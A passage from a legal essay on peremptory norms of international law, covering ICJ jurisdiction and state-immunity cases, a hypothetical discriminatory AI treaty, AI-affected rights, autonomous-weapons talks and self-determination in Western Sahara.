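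In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal could not sue Indonesia before the International Court of Justice because Indonesia had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. It instead sued Australia, which had, over Australia's Timor Gap Treaty with Indonesia. The Court agreed that self-determination is an obligation *erga omnes*, but said that the character of a norm and consent to jurisdiction "are two different things". By fourteen votes to two, it declined to decide the case because it could not judge Australia's conduct without first ruling on whether Indonesia was lawfully in East Timor.

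This decision is the most damaging one for anyone who expects courts to enforce Article 53 against treaties. A ruling that a treaty is void affects every party to it, so one party that stays outside the Court's jurisdiction can protect the others from such a ruling.

The Court applied the same principle to a direct claim in *DRC v. Rwanda* (2006). The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda of genocide and other grave abuses on Congolese territory. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation excluding Article IX, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes under the Convention, and the Congo argued that a peremptory norm overrode the reservation. The Court recognized the ban on genocide as peremptory, a status it had never before affirmed so clearly for any norm. It still found, by fifteen votes to two, that it had no jurisdiction. No peremptory norm requires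 a state to accept a court's jurisdiction, and the reservation only kept the Court from deciding whether Rwanda had committed genocide, without permitting Rwanda to commit it.

The Congo also relied on Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, which gives the ICJ jurisdiction over some disputes about peremptory norms. Both states were parties, but the Court held that the Vienna Convention governs only treaties concluded after it came into force for the states concerned, and the Genocide Convention is older. The Court also did not regard Article 66 as customary law, so it could not apply on that basis.

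Five judges who agreed with the result wrote separately that it was a serious concern that states could still choose whether to answer claims of genocide in court. They were right, since a government that expects such a claim has the most reason to reject the Court's jurisdiction. But the decision is hard to fault legally, because Article 53 only limits what states may agree to do and does not create a court or give one jurisdiction.

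### Torture claims and state immunity

National courts seem a natural alternative because they can hear a case without the defendant's consent. The main exception is foreign states, which generally have immunity for their official acts under customary international law.

Sulaiman Al-Adsani, a British and Kuwaiti national, said that agents of the Kuwaiti government beat him for days in a state prison in 1991 and that he was later badly burned. English courts dismissed his claim against Kuwait because Kuwait had state immunity. In *Al-Adsani v. United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the United Kingdom had not violated the ban on torture, since the torture took place elsewhere and British officials had no part in it. The court also held, by nine votes to eight, that the dismissal did not violate his right of access to a court.

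The majority accepted that the ban on torture is peremptory, but it found no settled rule that a state loses its immunity from a civil claim for torture committed abroad. Six of the eight dissenters replied in a joint opinion that a higher rule prevails over a lower one, so Kuwait could not use immunity to escape the consequences of torture.

The ICJ took the majority's side in *Germany v. Italy* (2012). Italian courts had let victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany, beginning with Luigi Ferrini, whom German forces deported to forced labour in 1944. The Court held, by twelve votes to three, that Italy had violated Germany's immunity.

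The Court's main argument distinguishes substantive rules, which determine what a state may do, from procedural rules, which determine which court may judge it. The ban on forced labour is substantive and immunity is procedural, so Italy could respect both, and the higher rule had no conflicting rule to override. The Court also made the practical argument that if immunity depended on how grave the crime was, a judge would have to examine the facts before knowing whether the state had to appear, and a claimant could defeat immunity by wording the accusation skilfully.

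In October 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court refused to apply the ICJ's ruling in Italy. It accepted the ICJ's account of international law but held that immunity for war crimes and crimes against humanity could not become part of Italian law, because the constitution guarantees victims access to a judge. As in *Kadi*, the court protected rights within its own legal system, while the international rule remained in force outside it. Italian courts began hearing the claims again, and Germany sued Italy a second time in 2022. Italy then created its own compensation fund, so Italian taxpayers may end up paying the victims of German crimes.

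### Orakhelashvili's objection

In *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, Orakhelashvili calls the distinction between procedural and substantive rules "ill-advised". He argues that peremptory norms are meant to stop states from validating breaches through their dealings with one another, and that governments defend immunity largely because lawsuits over atrocities irritate friendly states. He also relies on the Commission's conclusion 14, under which no customary rule can arise if it would conflict with an existing peremptory norm. If so, custom could never have granted immunity for torture.

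That last argument depends on immunity conflicting with the ban on torture, and the ICJ denied that it does. His better argument builds on a point from Dire Tladi, who told the Commission that immunity is more closely related to the underlying norm than consent to jurisdiction is. If the Congo cannot sue Rwanda at the ICJ, it may still complain elsewhere, but a victim may have no remedy anywhere if his own government will not act and every foreign court grants immunity. It is then somewhat artificial to call immunity merely procedural.

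Orakhelashvili overstates his case when he also claims the Commission's support. Tladi first proposed that officials should have no immunity for offences that peremptory norms prohibit. The Commission replaced this with conclusion 22, which leaves open what further consequences particular norms may have. Orakhelashvili correctly reads the change as a refusal to endorse the ICJ's approach, but the Commission did not endorse his approach either. He adds that few governments besides the United Kingdom and Japan defended immunity in the debate, but those that said nothing may have been content to leave the question open.

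The ICJ is right that the two rules do not strictly conflict, but this does not show that the immunity is justified. The immunity is only custom, so states can change it, and such a change can begin with national courts refusing to grant it. In 2021 a court in Seoul followed Italy's example and ordered Japan to compensate twelve women whom its forces had kept as sexual slaves during the Second World War.

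### What every state must do after a serious breach

Even when no court can act, conclusion 19 gives other states duties when a state seriously breaches a peremptory norm, meaning that its failure to comply is gross or systematic. Other states must cooperate by lawful means to end the breach, and they must not recognize the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it.

The duty not to recognize has the clearest record. In 1976 South Africa declared independence for Transkei, one of the "homelands" it had created to treat Black South Africans as foreigners. The General Assembly told states not to recognize it, and none except South Africa did. But non-recognition must not harm the victims. When the ICJ told states in 1971 to treat South Africa's rule over Namibia as illegal, it made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages.

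The duty not to assist can matter more in practice, since a state that relies on foreign weapons, money or technology may have to end its breach if its suppliers stop supplying it. The duty to cooperate is the vaguest because it does not specify what each government must contribute, so a government that does very little can usually claim to have complied.

These duties do not abolish immunity. The ICJ held in *Germany v. Italy* that a court does not recognize a crime as lawful by granting immunity. The duties also do not allow states to answer one breach with another. Under conclusion 18, the usual excuses for breaking international law, such as necessity or retaliation for an earlier wrong, never justify violating a peremptory norm.

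### A complaint about a racist AI treaty

Suppose four states agree by treaty to screen housing and loan applicants with AI systems, and one clause requires the systems to lower the scores of a named ethnic minority. Uruguay is not a party to the treaty and none of its citizens has been harmed, but it believes the clause violates the peremptory ban on racial discrimination.

Uruguay cannot use the Vienna Convention's procedure for declaring the treaty void, because that procedure is open only to the treaty's parties. The International Law Commission's recommended procedure is worded broadly enough for a non-party to send a written claim, but it does not oblige the four parties to accept a court's jurisdiction.

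Uruguay's best route is the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, to which nearly all states belong. Article 22 lets a party take a dispute to the ICJ if negotiation fails. Uruguay should make a genuine attempt to negotiate first, because the Court dismissed Georgia's case against Russia in 2011 partly because Georgia had not done so. Standing should not be a serious obstacle. The Court would probably extend its reasoning on torture and genocide to this convention, especially as *Barcelona Traction* listed protection from racial discrimination among the obligations owed to all states.

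Jurisdiction would be a serious obstacle if any of the four states had made a reservation to Article 22, as China, India and the United States have. Under *DRC v. Rwanda*, Uruguay could not sue a state with such a reservation, even though the norm is peremptory.

Uruguay can sue the other two, and it should ask the Court to find that each defendant discriminates against people in its own territory and to order each to stop. In Nauru's case in 1992, the Court agreed to judge Australia alone although Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for the island. Uruguay should not ask the Court to declare the treaty void, because that would require a ruling on the rights of the two absent states, and *East Timor* suggests that the Court would refuse to give one. The defendants would answer that they have a duty to the absent states to carry out the treaty. Uruguay would reply that the 1965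 convention binds them whatever they have promised anyone else.

A clause that names an ethnic group is among the easiest forms of discrimination to prove on the merits. A claim against a clause that penalized foreign citizens would be much weaker, because the International Court of Justice held in Qatar v. United Arab Emirates (2021) that the convention on racial discrimination does not cover differences based on current nationality.

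Uruguay could also ask for a temporary order. The Gambia got one in about ten weeks, according to the dates in Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), but waited seven years for its final judgment. A final judgment would bind only Uruguay and the two defendants.

Uruguay could complain about the two states with reservations to the committee that supervises the 1965 convention. The committee can hear a complaint by any party to the convention against any other, but it can only make recommendations. Uruguay could also ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the ICJ. The request would need enough votes but not the consent of the states concerned, and the opinion would carry weight but not bind them.

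A suit against any of the four governments in Uruguay's courts would probably fail because of state immunity. But Uruguay can ban the systems at home. The treaty builds discrimination into every decision, which makes it plainly systematic, so Uruguay and all other states must not supply data or engineers to run the systems. Most likely, the Court would issue an order against the two states that accepted its jurisdiction, and the other two would keep using the systems for as long as they could build them or find a supplier.

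## Whether the recognized norms cover the rights AI affects most

Uruguay could rely on a peremptory norm because its complaint was about race. Most disputes over AI involve other rights, such as privacy and free expression, which are not on the International Law Commission's list. Governments that agreed to violate one of these rights might well break a human-rights treaty, but Article 53 would not make their agreement void.

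### Six rights outside the list

The table lists six rights that AI often affects. Its third column shows whether the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows states to suspend each right in an emergency.

| Right | On the Commission's list? | Suspension under the Covenant? | A case involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | No | Yes | In March 2025 a US judge approved a settlement over Clearview AI's collection of face images without consent |
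| Expression | No | Yes | In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on answers in which the chatbot Grok insulted President Erdoğan |
| Equality beyond race | No | Yes, but emergency measures may not discriminate solely on certain grounds, including sex and religion | In May 2025 a US judge provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over sue collectively over Workday's hiring software |
| Fair trial | No | Yes, though perhaps not its core | In October 2025 two US federal judges disclosed that staff had used AI to draft faulty court orders |
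| Political participation | No | Yes | In October 2025 an AI-generated video showed Catherine Connolly quitting Ireland's presidential election, which she went on to win |
| Work | No, except for slavery | Not in the Covenant, apart from bans on slavery and forced labour | In September 2025 the head of Salesforce said AI had helped it cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 |

These cases show how AI affects each right, but they don't establish that anyone violated it. Workday denies discriminating, for example, and the right to work does not guarantee anyone a particular job. Most of the cases also involve companies, and Article 53 applies to agreements between states, but governments could agree to require or permit similar practices.

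Suppose fifty governments agreed that every chatbot must pass its users' conversations to the police. Those that are parties to the Covenant would probably breach its protection of privacy, and some national courts might refuse to apply the agreement. The treaty would still be valid, so a government that regretted joining would have to withdraw or renegotiate.

### Why a ban on suspension is not enough

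The Covenant's list of rights that no state may suspend differs from the Commission's list partly because governments drew it up for another purpose. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that supervises the Covenant, explained in 2001 that some rights are on the list because suspending them could never become necessary. Freedom of belief is one example, since no emergency requires a government to dictate what people believe. Its inclusion shows that states must respect it in an emergency, but does not establish that states as a whole think no treaty could set it aside.

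The Committee also thought that some peremptory norms are missing from the Covenant's list. It gave departing from fundamental principles of fair trial, including the presumption of innocence, as an example of a violation of humanitarian law or peremptory norms that no emergency could justify. The core of a fair trial is therefore the best candidate in the table. But the Committee is a body of experts, so its opinion is not evidence of what states accept.

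A treaty's rules are not peremptory just because the treaty expressly forbids its parties to contract out of them. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 contain such clauses. Robert Kolb, a Geneva law professor, argues in the Lieber Institute's *International Humanitarian Law as Jus Cogens* (2025) that a state is responsible if it acts on an agreement contrary to one of these clauses, but that the agreement is void only if the rule it departs from is also peremptory under general international law. He gives the duty to fill in a particular card when capturing a prisoner of war as an example of a rule that plainly is not peremptory.

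### Racial discrimination by automated systems

The 1965 convention against racial discrimination covers measures with a discriminatory purpose or effect. An AI system that never receives an applicant's race can still have a discriminatory effect if it relies on postcodes or surnames. It is unclear whether the peremptory norm is as broad as the convention. The International Law Commission's earlier work is inconsistent on this norm. Its 2001 commentaries mention racial discrimination with apartheid in one place and alone in another, while its 2006 study group's conclusions mention apartheid but not racial discrimination.

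A treaty clause that told lenders to score people by race should be void. It is much harder to say the same of a clause requiring all parties to use one credit-scoring model that turns out to reject far more members of one minority. If the parties can correct the model, the treaty is probably valid and they have a duty to correct it.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows another limit. The tax authority's risk model used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator, which the country's data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. But in 2021 the ICJ ruled against Qatar, holding that the 1965 racial discrimination convention does not cover distinctions based on current nationality. A complainant would have to show that nationality stood in for ethnic origin, which may be difficult if the government keeps the model secret.

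### Surveillance that supports persecution

Mass surveillance can be a means of committing a crime against humanity, though it is not one in itself. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, persecution means intentionally and severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the identity of their group. It counts as a crime against humanity only as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and only in connection with other crimes or acts that the statute lists. The group may be political, religious or defined by gender, so the ban on crimes against humanity can protect people whom the norm on racial discrimination does not.

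Chinese police in Xinjiang used a data platform that flagged people for investigation, sometimes for ordinary behaviour such as using a lot of electricity. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups there, together with wider restrictions on them, may constitute crimes against humanity. China rejects this conclusion.

A treaty to build a surveillance platform for persecuting a group would be void. A general treaty on sharing police software would not be void, even if one party later used the software for persecution, but the other parties would then have to stop helping it. The norm therefore covers the worst uses of surveillance but does not protect someone whose government merely reads everyone's messages.

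### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The A News explainer *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Humanitarian law already applies to such weapons, but it is harder to decide which parts of that law are peremptory.

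Kolb counts the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, the ban on excessive harm to civilians, and the duty to take precautions as peremptory norms. He warns that a rule isn't peremptory just because breaching it is a war crime, since some war crimes breach ordinary rules. The International Law Commission's list mentions only "basic rules". Its study group's 2006 report used that phrase for the ban on hostilities directed at civilians, which is much narrower than the set of rules Kolb includes.

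The choice between these readings could decide whether a treaty is void. If two governments agreed to use drones programmed to kill anyone in a given district, including civilians, the agreement would be void on either reading. If they agreed to use drones that can recognize soldiers but cannot judge whether an attack would kill too many bystanders, the agreement would probably be void only on Kolb's reading. Neither reading forbids a weapon because it is autonomous.

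Governments have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

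The UN conference on autonomous weapons ended early on 21 November without agreeing on binding rules. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

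The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed to a resolution that a General Assembly committee had approved the previous month, in which 163 states, about 84 percent of the UN's members, called for negotiations. But a call to negotiate a rule suggests that the rule does not exist yet, and it does not show that these states would refuse to let anyone contract out of it.

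### How the Commission compiled its list

The International Law Commission took the eight norms from its earlier work without testing whether states accept them. The Commission explains in its commentary to conclusion 23, which introduces the list, that even an incomplete list of tested norms would have required a detailed study of many candidates. It considered such a study outside the scope of a project on method.

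In that earlier work, the Commission was more confident about some norms than others. In 2001 it wrote that the peremptory status of the ban on aggression was "generally agreed", but only that there "seems to be widespread agreement" about several others. The 2022 annex lists all eight norms without these distinctions. It also leaves out some norms from the earlier work, so the Commission must have chosen among them, and the commentary does not fully explain how.

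In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, published on Völkerrechtsblog about an earlier draft, Marco Vöhringer objects that the Commission relied on its own previous opinions after telling others to look for acceptance by states. He traces the entry on humanitarian law to the 2001 project, which based it on statements by the ICJ and gave no evidence that states regarded these rules as peremptory. He would have preferred a few norms that the Commission had properly tested, or no list at all. The Netherlands saw "no added value" in including a list.

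Vöhringer is right about the inconsistency, and testing even two or three norms would have shown lawyers how the method works. But the lack of testing matters much more for the scope of "racial discrimination" and "basic rules", the entries most relevant to AI, than for genocide or slavery, where evidence of acceptance should be easy to find.

### Very narrow or very vague

Erika de Wet described an emerging international value system in 2006 but later became much more doubtful about what peremptory norms could do for it. In *Entrenching international values through positive law*, de Wet (2019) argues that the content of these norms is "either very narrow or very vague". Courts usually apply them only to forbidden conduct, without adding duties to prevent or punish it. Even where a ban is absolute, as with torture, states disagree about what it covers. Bans with exceptions are vaguer still.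 The ban on force, for instance, allows self-defence, so a government can narrow the ban by reading self-defence more broadly.

De Wet infers that states do not agree on the underlying values. That does not quite follow, because people can share a value and still disagree about hard cases, as they do about murder. But her description fits AI well, since the norm on racial discrimination, which is highly relevant to AI, has uncertain limits, and the fairly clear ban on slavery has little to do with most AI systems.

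De Wet also warns that placing a few prohibitions above all others may suggest that the remaining human rights matter less, and so weaken respect for them. A government could, for example, defend a surveillance treaty by pointing out that privacy is not peremptory. But she does not show that this has happened, and adding rights to the list would create the same problem for those still left off it.

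### New norms from the Inter-American Court

States can create a peremptory norm by accepting it, and courts can interpret an existing one more broadly. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also declared new ones itself. In 2003 it held that the principle of equality and non-discrimination had become peremptory, and the grounds it named included race, sex, religion and age. If the court is right, a treaty requiring AI systems to reject older job applicants would be void. But the only form of discrimination mentioned in the International Law Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms is racial discrimination.

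Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what human rights require of states in the climate emergency. The court's *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025) declares another peremptory norm, a ban on causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment.

1. Peremptory norms already protect fundamental human rights.
2. Nobody can enjoy those rights on a planet that no longer supports healthy life.
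3. Under the principle of effectiveness, courts must interpret the law so that its rights and duties achieve their purpose.
4. International law must therefore prohibit conduct that irreversibly destroys the conditions for life, and this prohibition must itself be peremptory.

The judges approved the finding by four votes to three, according to I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*. Two years earlier, in a case about pollution from a Peruvian smelter, the court had called only for the "progressive recognition" of such a norm.

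The court's president, Hernández López (2025), was among the dissenters. In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernandez López*, she argues that states have not accepted the norm as Article 53 requires. The Paris Agreement leaves them wide discretion, and environmental law generally weighs harm against other aims, allowing some damage after an impact assessment, whereas the ban on torture allows no such balancing. She would call the duty an obligation *erga omnes*, which would let every state object to a breach but would not void any treaty.

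In Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis*, Markus Gehring defends the finding but acknowledges that the court did not follow the International Law Commission's method. He suggests interpreting the requirement of acceptance "more dynamically" when human life is at risk. That danger gives states a reason to accept a norm, but it is not evidence that they have accepted it.

The argument from effectiveness would also extend peremptory status too far. People need courts and police to protect them from torture, yet a treaty that cut spending on courts would not be void for that reason alone. The same reasoning could make privacy and a free press peremptory, because both help to prevent persecution. DPLF's *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* makes the related criticism that peremptory norms prohibit certain conduct but do not cover every right that the conduct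 may violate.

Some states support the norm. In separate climate proceedings at the ICJ, Gehring reports, Burkina Faso called protection of the climate peremptory, and Panama and Ghana stressed that a ban on large-scale atmospheric pollution might be. Vanuatu, Samoa, El Salvador and Kiribati made similar arguments about the right to a healthy environment. Gehring sees support from all parts of the world, but these seven states are all in the Pacific, Central America or West Africa. He also reports that several states explicitly denied that some or all climate norms are peremptory. This is far from acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states. The ICJ's own opinion, in July 2025, recognized climate duties *erga omnes* but did not declare any of them peremptory.

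### Could there be a peremptory norm on AI?

Scientists, former politicians and others launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Its examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human control. An ordinary treaty could contain all of these bans without their being peremptory norms. If they were peremptory, no group of states could later agree to exempt itself, and no state could escape them by objecting.

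That addition would be valuable where one country's system could harm everyone. A treaty among ten states to release self-copying AI would endanger people in the other 183, who had no say in it. Acting early could also help. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons, in a protocol to the same convention on conventional weapons, before armies had come to depend on them. But that ban was an ordinary treaty rule, so it supports banning early but doesn't show that the ban must be peremptory.

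Making privacy or expression peremptory would cause more trouble. Governments limit both every day, often with good reason, so states would first have to agree which limits are acceptable. If privacy were peremptory, one excessive clause in a new agreement on airline passenger data could void the whole agreement, including the clauses that protect passengers. Governments that feared this would have reason to dispute the status of other peremptory norms too, and some already object to the current list.

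A narrow ban on specified conduct would carry less of this risk. For example, states could prohibit AI systems built to identify members of a group for persecution, which would mostly spell out the existing norm on crimes against humanity. A ban on weapons that target people without human control would go further. It has wide support, but it would first have to become a general rule, and governments in Geneva have not yet decided whether the text they are developing will be binding.

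## Self-determination as a limit on universal AI values and on their rejection

A government can reject a universal rule about AI in the name of its people's self-determination. A people can make the same appeal against its own government if the government accepted such a rule without consulting them. Self-determination is on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms, so either appeal might invalidate a treaty, depending largely on who holds the right and how much of it is peremptory.

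### Status abroad and a say at home

Both of the UN's 1966 human-rights covenants begin with the right to self-determination, which lawyers divide into an external and an internal side. Under the external side, a people may choose independence or union with another state, and no foreign power may rule it against its will, so annexing a country violates the right. The internal side is a people's right to a say in its own government, which rigged elections violate.

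The Supreme Court of Canada relied on this division in 1998, when it considered whether Quebec could secede without the rest of the country's agreement. It held that a people normally exercises self-determination inside an existing state. Colonies and peoples under foreign subjugation may leave, and the court left open whether a people shut out of its own government may do so too. Quebec's people were in none of these positions.

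Governments accept the external side of self-determination much more readily than the internal side. When India joined the covenants in 1979, it declared that the right belongs only to peoples under foreign domination and not to part of the population of an independent state. France, West Germany and the Netherlands objected. Such disagreement makes it hard to show that states as a whole regard the internal side as peremptory.

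No treaty defines a "people". During decolonization, states mostly defined peoples by territory, so the people of a colony were its inhabitants, whatever languages they spoke. Outside decolonization, lawyers look for a shared history, language or culture, a connection with a place, and a sense of being one people. Governments often resist the label because a people can claim a political status of its own, whereas members of a minority can claim only the right to keep their culture, religion and language.

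### The International Court on Chagos and Palestine

In 1965 the United Kingdom detached the Chagos Islands from its colony Mauritius. It later removed all the islanders so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia. Mauritian ministers had agreed to the detachment, but in a 2019 advisory opinion the ICJ gave their agreement little weight because they were under British authority at the time. The Court found that the detachment did not reflect the free and genuine will of the people concerned. It called self-determination a fundamental human right and an obligation *erga omnes*, but did not call it a peremptory norm. Judge Patrick Robinson wrote separately that it should have.

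The Court upheld the rights of the people of Mauritius, of whom the Chagossians are a small part. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty that would return the islands to Mauritius and lease Diego Garcia back for 99 years. Two women born on Diego Garcia asked a London court to stop the signing, complaining that nobody had consulted them, but they only delayed it by a few hours. States can thus respect the self-determination of a whole people in a treaty and still ignore the members it affects most.

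In its advisory opinion on the Occupied Palestinian Territory, the International Court of Justice (2024) held that self-determination is a peremptory norm "in cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". The International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms has no such restriction. Commentary published by Cambridge University Press notes that the Court affirmed the right's peremptory status for the first time but did not go beyond that.

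The restriction could mean that self-determination is peremptory only under occupation, or merely that the Court decided no more than it had to. The second reading is better, because the Court had just cited a series of General Assembly resolutions on decolonization, and it would be odd to rely on them and then give colonies a weaker right than occupied territories. *Separate opinion of Judge Gómez Robledo* (2024) extended the point from unlawful occupation to foreign domination generally. The peremptory rank of external self-determination is now fairly secure, but neither reading helps a people whose complaint is about its own government, and the peremptory rank of internal self-determination remains unproven.

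### Western Sahara and the missing consent

EU courts provide the best example of an agreement failing because a people had not consented to it. Morocco took over most of Western Sahara after Spain, the colonial power, withdrew in the 1970s. The EU and Morocco then made agreements that affected the territory of a third party, the people of Western Sahara, just as the Timor Gap Treaty between Australia and Indonesia affected the territory of the East Timorese.

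In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the EU's trade agreement with Morocco as not covering Western Sahara. It added that the territory's people were a third party, whose consent the EU would need before applying the agreement there, whether this helped or harmed them. In 2018, the court interpreted a fisheries agreement similarly narrowly. The EU and Morocco responded with an exchange of letters, which they signed on 25 October 2018, according to the Council of the EU. The letters expressly extended the trade agreement's tariff preferences to Western Sahara, so a court could no longer interpret the agreement as excluding the territory.

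The European Commission had consulted people and organizations in the territory and reported that most of those who took part were in favour. Front Polisario, the movement that had brought the 2016 case, sued again. In 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions approving the new trade and fisheries agreements, and the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the result on 4 October 2024.

The Court of Justice held that the Commission had wrongly consulted the territory's *population*, meaning whoever lives there, instead of its *people*, the political unit that holds the right to self-determination. By Polisario's uncontested figures, there are about 500,000 Sahrawis, half of them in refugee camps in Algeria and only a quarter in the part of the territory that Morocco controls. The Commission estimated that just 25 percent of the territory's current inhabitants were of Sahrawi origin. If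 residents could consent on behalf of the people, a state could take a territory, settle it and then obtain consent from its own settlers.

The EU institutions replied that a treaty cannot bind a third party, so the Sahrawi people had lost nothing. The court accepted that the agreement placed no legal obligation on them, but held that applying it in their territory could still violate their right to self-determination. The EU's decision to approve the agreement was therefore valid only if they consented.

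The court then weakened this requirement by allowing consent to be presumed if the agreement imposes no obligation on the people and gives them a specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit in proportion to the use of their natural resources. The agreement must also guarantee sustainable use and provide regular checks that the people receive the benefit. Polisario cannot defeat the presumption just by objecting, and would have to show that the benefits or the checks fall short. The 2019 agreements failed because they gave the Sahrawi people no such benefit.

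Presumed consent is the least convincing part of the judgment. A people that receives a fair payment may still prefer to leave its phosphates in the ground until it governs itself, and its right to decide includes the right to refuse. The court recognized this in 2016, when it required consent even to an agreement that would benefit the people.

The judgment is also narrower than a ruling under Article 53. The court relied on self-determination and the ordinary rule that treaties do not affect third parties without their consent, and did not hold that a peremptory norm had voided anything. It annulled the EU's own decision but did not declare the agreement void between the EU and Morocco. It did not call Morocco an occupying power, although the General Assembly had referred in 1979 to Morocco's occupation. Even so, Verfassungsblog's *Whose Consent?* (2024) observes that the court had never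 before annulled an EU act for violating international law.

The press release *Western Sahara* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2024) explains that the court kept the trade decision in effect for another twelve months to avoid serious harm to the EU's external relations. The Council of the EU (2025) authorized new negotiations on 10 September 2025 and approved the signature of a new agreement 22 days later. The agreement has applied provisionally since 3 October, one day before the old preferences would have lapsed. It is hard to see how anyone could have consulted a people scattered across several countries in three weeks. *Provisional EU-Morocco agreement and consultation of Western Sahara* (Agirregoitia Martínez, 2025), a question from a member of the European Parliament, soon raised this point.

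The new agreement seems designed to meet the conditions for presumed consent. Infobae's *La crisis en Ceuta congela en el Parlamento Europeo la votación* (2026) reports that it provides for a yearly exchange of information on how the benefits reach the Sahrawi population. Judges will have to decide whether those benefits reach the Sahrawi people as a whole, including the half who live in Algeria, or mainly the territory's residents. The Official Journal of the EU's *Case T-908/25* (2026) reports that Polisario challenged the agreement on 27 December 2025. Western Sahara Resource Watch's *The CJEU Court Cases*, a campaign group's list, also includes a challenge to new labels that name regions such as "Dakhla-Oued Eddahab" instead of Western Sahara. The court ruled in 2024 that labels on the territory's melons and tomatoes must name Western Sahara alone.

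The European Parliament still has to approve the agreement. Infobae reported in September 2026 that Parliament would probably vote no, because members were angry with Morocco over a mass migrant crossing into the Spanish city of Ceuta. *La crisis de Ceuta reabre en Bruselas el debate* (García, 2026) reported that the vote still had no date on 25 October. The agreement could therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with Sahrawi consent.

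Polisario's political position has weakened. In October 2025 the UN Security Council made Morocco's autonomy plan the preferred basis for negotiations, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face aux avancées marocaines, le Polisario se réunit en Espagne* (2026) describes. Autonomy would give the Sahrawi people a form of internal self-determination. It could satisfy their right if they freely chose it, but the Council cannot choose it for them.

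### Imposing AI values on a people

These cases help test the claim that governments may not impose uniform AI values on peoples who had no part in choosing them. The claim is strongest for a people under foreign rule. Suppose an occupying power joins a treaty requiring AI tutors in all schools, expressly including those in the occupied territory, to teach that the territory belongs to the occupier. The treaty would help entrench the occupation and deny the people a choice of political status, so it would probably be void even on the narrowest reading of the 2024 opinion. If the treaty did not expressly cover schools in the territory, a court could read it as not applying there.

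A people with its own state has a weaker legal case, because even an unelected government can bind it by treaty. The people's complaint then concerns internal self-determination, and is a much better argument against the treaty's legitimacy than against its validity.

The treaty does not bind peoples whose governments stay outside it, but its values may still reach them if the companies whose AI systems everyone uses are based in states that are parties. The Western Sahara judgment is of limited help to these peoples. In that case, the EU and Morocco had arranged for Moroccan officials to carry out their agreement in Sahrawi territory. A company that sells the same chatbot everywhere leaves foreign governments free to regulate or ban it. That freedom may be of little use to a small country that cannot build its own system, which is a good reason to consult such countries but not a ground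 for holding the treaty void.

The content of the clause matters as much as who agreed to it. A ban on AI systems that help torturers takes no legitimate choice away from any people, because a people's right to self-determination does not include a power to torture some of its members. A clause on what AI systems must teach about God or marriage takes over decisions that are central to a people's cultural development. The self-determination objection is therefore strong against a detailed set of common values and very weak against a short list of minimum human-rights requirements.

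Governments would misuse even the EU court's generous test if they presumed everyone's consent on the ground that everyone benefits from safe AI. The test requires a benefit that someone can measure and check, such as tariff savings. Here, the parties would be arguing about whether a people benefits at all from having machines teach its children another society's values.

### When a government silences its people

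Another argument holds that a government that silences its people cannot invoke their self-determination to reject universal minimum standards of human rights. Suppose a government rejects a ban on using AI to track down its critics, saying that its people value harmony over dissent. It may be right, but no one can check the claim, because the government has jailed those who would deny it.

The right to self-determination belongs to peoples, not governments. The Human Rights Committee calls its realization an essential condition for individual human rights, in a passage that the ICJ quoted in 2024. Self-determination also depends on individual rights, because people who cannot safely speak or meet cannot freely determine much.

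Critics of universalism would see a danger here, because colonial powers also claimed that certain rulers did not really represent their people, and then ruled those people themselves. The danger is real, but the argument does not justify foreign rule. Other states may refuse to treat a government's statements as evidence of what its people want, but that gives them no right to speak or choose for those people. The government also keeps its legal power to stay out of a treaty, so the argument matters mainly for norms that bind without consent and for judgments about legitimacy.

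The argument also depends less on silencing than it seems to. A freely elected government cannot use self-determination to defend torture either, because the protection belongs to the victim and no majority can give it away. Silencing matters more for questions that peremptory norms leave open, such as how AI systems should discuss religion. On those questions, a government's claim to speak for its people deserves respect if the people could have contradicted it. Elections are the clearest sign that they could, though the consultation Rawls expects of decent peoples might be enough if dissenters were safe.

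### Indigenous claims over data and language models

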